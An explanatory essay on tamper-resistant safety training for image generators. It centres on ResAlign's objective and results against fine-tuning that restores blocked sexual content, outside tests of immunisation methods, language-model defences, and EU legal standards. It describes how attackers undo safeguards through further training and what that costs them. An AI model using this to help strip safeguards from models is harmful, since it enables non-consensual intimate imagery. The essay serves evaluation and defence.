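In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates changes that users might make to the model. A program repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy, measures how much of the blocked ability has returned, and adjusts the real model so that less returns next time. The term overlaps with "immunisation", since IMMA also simulates a user's changes.

The clearest example for image models is ResAlign, from Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*. The upper level of the problem belongs to the developer:

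choose θ to minimise H(θ) + αR(θ) + β[H(θ′) − H(θ)]

The lower level produces θ′, the weights after a user's fine-tuning:

θ′ is the φ that minimises F(φ) + ‖φ − θ‖² / 2γ

H measures how good the model is at making the blocked pictures, so the developer wants it low. R measures how far the model has moved from the original on ordinary requests. The last term of the upper level, in square brackets, is how much of the blocked ability comes back after fine-tuning. α and β are the weights the developer gives to ordinary quality and to this recovery.

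In the lower level, F is the model's error on the user's own pictures, which fine-tuning reduces. The second term keeps the result close to the starting point θ, because people usually fine-tune for a short time and don't move the weights far. A larger γ allows more movement. This approximation also saves a lot of computation, because the program can calculate how to adjust θ from the end result alone, without storing every step that led to it.

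The recovery term can change which model the developer should prefer. Suppose two models draw ordinary pictures equally well, but model A scores 1 on H at release and 6 after fine-tuning, while model B scores 2 and then 3. With β = 0, which ignores fine-tuning, A is preferable because its total is lower, at 1 compared with 2. With β = 1, A's total is 1 + 5 = 6 and B's is 2 + 1 = 3, so B is preferable.

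Li and colleagues tested ResAlign on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using it to block sexual content. The table shows the share of test requests that produced a sexual picture before and after 200 steps of fine-tuning on two collections of harmless pictures.

| Model | At release | After fine-tuning on DreamBench++ | After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no safeguard | 36.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
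| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

AdvUnlearn was the best of the older methods at release but one of the worst after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. It also came second to last in the general test by Alam and colleagues, so two research groups found the same weakness.

ResAlign did much better than the others, but 6.9% is still about one request in 15. If every attempt had that chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 51% chance of getting at least one sexual picture. When the researchers mixed sexual pictures into the fine-tuning data, ResAlign still did better than the others, but its harmful output rose as the proportion of those pictures grew. Li and colleagues think perfect resistance to harmful data may be impossible, because an attacker can teach the model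 the blocked ability like any other, and diffusion models learn well from a few examples.

### What happens under longer or different training

Outside tests have been less favourable than the developers' own. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined four immunisation methods, including IMMA, and found that protection often failed when the fine-tuning differed from what the developer had simulated. The four did not include GIFT, ResAlign or SHACE, so this isn't direct evidence against them. But ResAlign also relies on simulation, and it can simulate many kinds of fine-tuning but not all.

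The most systematic evidence on longer training comes from language models, and none of the work discussed here includes a comparable study of image models. Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen defences and tested six on four models at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end of fine-tuning than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. But one defence kept harmful output low on one model throughout, and in some runs the attacker recovered the harmful ability only by damaging the model's general ability.

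Zloczower and colleagues attribute the failures to the order in which the two sides act. The developer must choose a defence before release, while the attacker can examine the released model and then decide how long to train. Most of the defences protect the model only within a certain distance of its released weights or against a simulated attack of a certain length, and enough training exceeds either limit. ResAlign simulated between 5 and 30 steps of fine-tuning. Its protection held up fairly well after 500 steps of harmless fine-tuning, but there is no reason to think it would last indefinitely.

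PATCHER, a newer defence for language models, gives some reason for optimism. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that PATCHER's advantage over other methods stays about the same as the attacker trains for longer. However, those other methods are weaker defences, and a model protected by PATCHER could keep its advantage over them while still becoming more harmful.

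Filtering the training data might last longer than any of these repairs, because the model never learns the material. Kamachee and colleagues say that researchers don't yet fully understand how filtering affects a diffusion model's resistance to harmful fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study of language models, found that filtering out texts about dangerous biology before training made that knowledge much harder to restore than adding safeguards after training did.

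That result may not carry over to nudity. Dangerous biology consists of many separate facts that a model has to learn from a lot of text, while a picture model that already draws people well has less to learn. In the image experiment with filtered pictures of children, a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning undid most of the effect. Repeating *Deep Ignorance* with a large image model and nudity as the filtered subject would be useful, but training several large models for the comparison would be expensive.

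### How to read a claim of resistance

A claim that a model "resists 2,500 steps" means little without knowing who tested it, what kind of training they used, and how the safeguard affected ordinary pictures. The main image experiments differ on all three. FID in the table is a standard measure of how far generated pictures are from real photographs, and lower is better. The studies measured it differently, so FID scores can be compared only within a row.

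| Method and blocked content | Further training in the test | Ordinary pictures | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA, explicit content | Up to 2,500 steps on explicit pictures | Much worse, even for unrelated subjects | GIFT's developers |
| GIFT, explicit content | Up to 2,500 steps on explicit pictures | Mostly close to the original | GIFT's developers |
| ResAlign, sexual content | Up to 500 steps on harmless pictures | FID of 18.2, against 16.9 for the original | ResAlign's developers |
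| SHACE, guns | Up to 600 steps on harmless pictures | FID of 32.1, against 32.8 to 35.9 for rival methods | SHACE's developers |

Developers ran nearly all of these tests on their own methods. This matters even if they are honest, because they naturally test the attacks they had in mind while designing the defence. Developers of rival methods have an incentive to make a defence look weak. The developers of SHACE, a rival method, retested ResAlign on guns and found that success on the harder test rose from 36% to 56% after the model learned the dog. That looks much worse than ResAlign's own results, but ResAlign's developers had concentrated on sexual content. Tests by groups with no defence of their own, such as the comparison of the four immunisation methods, deserve more weight.

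The kind of training matters more than the number of steps. ResAlign's 500 steps used harmless pictures and GIFT's 2,500 used explicit ones, so GIFT's test is much closer to what a maker of nudification software would do. It also helps to test fine-tuning methods that the developer didn't prepare for. SHACE's developers chose the stable heads by studying three methods and then tried two others. With each of those two, success at producing a gun on the basic test rose only from 0% to 4%.

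Steps are also a poor measure of effort. At an assumed two steps a second, 2,500 steps take about 21 minutes, not much longer than training an ordinary adapter. A better test would train the protected model until it relearned the subject or became useless, then compare the time taken with that for an unprotected model. If training takes ten minutes for the unprotected model and 20 for the protected one, the safeguard has added ten minutes of work. Zloczower and colleagues similarly recommend plotting harm and general ability throughout training rather than reporting a single stopping point.

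In all the image tests in the table, models generated pictures from written requests. A nudification tool edits a photograph of someone, so the table doesn't show how well any of these methods would protect an image editor. Most of the detailed results come from versions of Stable Diffusion released in 2022, but Alam and colleagues found the same weaknesses in newer models, which suggests that they are not limited to the old ones.

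### One person pays and everyone else downloads

Suppose that, with a much better safeguard, restoring the blocked ability takes 100 hours of graphics-processor time at $2 an hour. One person who does this pays $200. If that person publishes the altered model and 10,000 people download it, the cost works out to two cents per download, and it keeps falling as more people download the model. These numbers are assumptions, and 100 hours is a generous estimate of the safeguard's strength given how little training the experiments involved.

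| Cost of restoring the ability | People who get a copy | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1 | $200 |
| $200 | 10,000 | $0.02 |
| $20,000 | 10,000 | $2 |
| $200 | 100 | $2 |

By this measure, making a safeguard a hundred times stronger achieves as much as cutting the number of downloads to a hundredth. But the cost per person is an average, and in practice one person pays the full cost of removing the safeguard while the others usually pay nothing. A stronger safeguard therefore has to deter that first person. Once someone has removed it, only limiting the spread of the altered copy makes a difference to the others.

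People are willing to do this work for others. According to Ding and colleagues, people have fine-tuned open models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux into tens of thousands of variants designed to make non-consensual intimate images. The celebrity adapters on Civitai averaged 430 downloads each, and at that rate a $200 alteration would cost about 47 cents per download.

A cost of $20,000 would probably deter most volunteers, but it might not stop a business. A nudification site that charges $10 a month would recover the money from 2,000 monthly payments. The site also has no reason to publish its altered model, so removing files from hubs would not affect it, and the authorities would have to act against the site itself.

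For everyone else, these safeguards depend on hubs refusing or removing altered copies. Kamachee and colleagues describe a cycle in which people download a model, modify it and upload the result for others to modify again. They consider this cycle easiest to interrupt at developers and hubs. When a model resists fine-tuning, fewer people can produce altered copies, so hubs have fewer to find. Removing those copies quickly forces each new user to search longer or do the work again. Without removal, even a safeguard that stops 9,999 people out of 10,000 fails if the last one succeeds and shares the file.

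### Whether any method is good enough for the law

The European ban refers to the state of the art in describing adequate safeguards, which should withstand circumvention that requires no significant technical modification. Whether they must survive fine-tuning therefore depends on whether fine-tuning counts as a significant modification.

If it does, a developer could make a good case for a method like ResAlign. In the published test, the share of requests that produced sexual pictures fell from 36% to 0.14%. This might be enough under recital 12, though the article itself is stricter. The developer would still have to repeat the test with photographs of people, because the ban concerns identifiable people and the published test didn't cover them.

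If ordinary fine-tuning does not count as significant, the case is much weaker. After the harmless fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, the reduction was only about 81%, and people who deliberately train a model on sexual pictures would presumably lower it further. No published method has been shown to reliably prevent relearning by someone who can choose the training data and train for as long as they like. If the law required that, no open-weight image model that can draw realistic people would clearly pass today.

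"State of the art" normally means the best available, which is a lower standard than perfect protection. A developer who releases an image editor with no safeguard in the weights would find it hard to argue that none was available. ResAlign's code is public, and applying it to Stable Diffusion took about one hour on a single graphics processor. Larger models would need more computation, but the amount should be small compared with training them.

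Companies seem to be well behind the research. Of the ten technical reports on open video models that Kamachee and colleagues read, only the one for Cosmos discussed safeguards added after training. Most of the methods were designed for image models, but Kamachee and colleagues say they apply equally well to video. A developer might argue that "state of the art" means what other companies normally do, but that reading would unfortunately let companies keep the standard low by all doing nothing.

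A reasonable standard today would be to filter the training data, erase any unwanted capability that remains, and publish test results from before and after several kinds of fine-tuning, including deliberate retraining by an outside group. The tests would probably show that the safeguard eventually fails, but they would also give a regulator some idea of how much work it takes to break it, which developers currently don't report.
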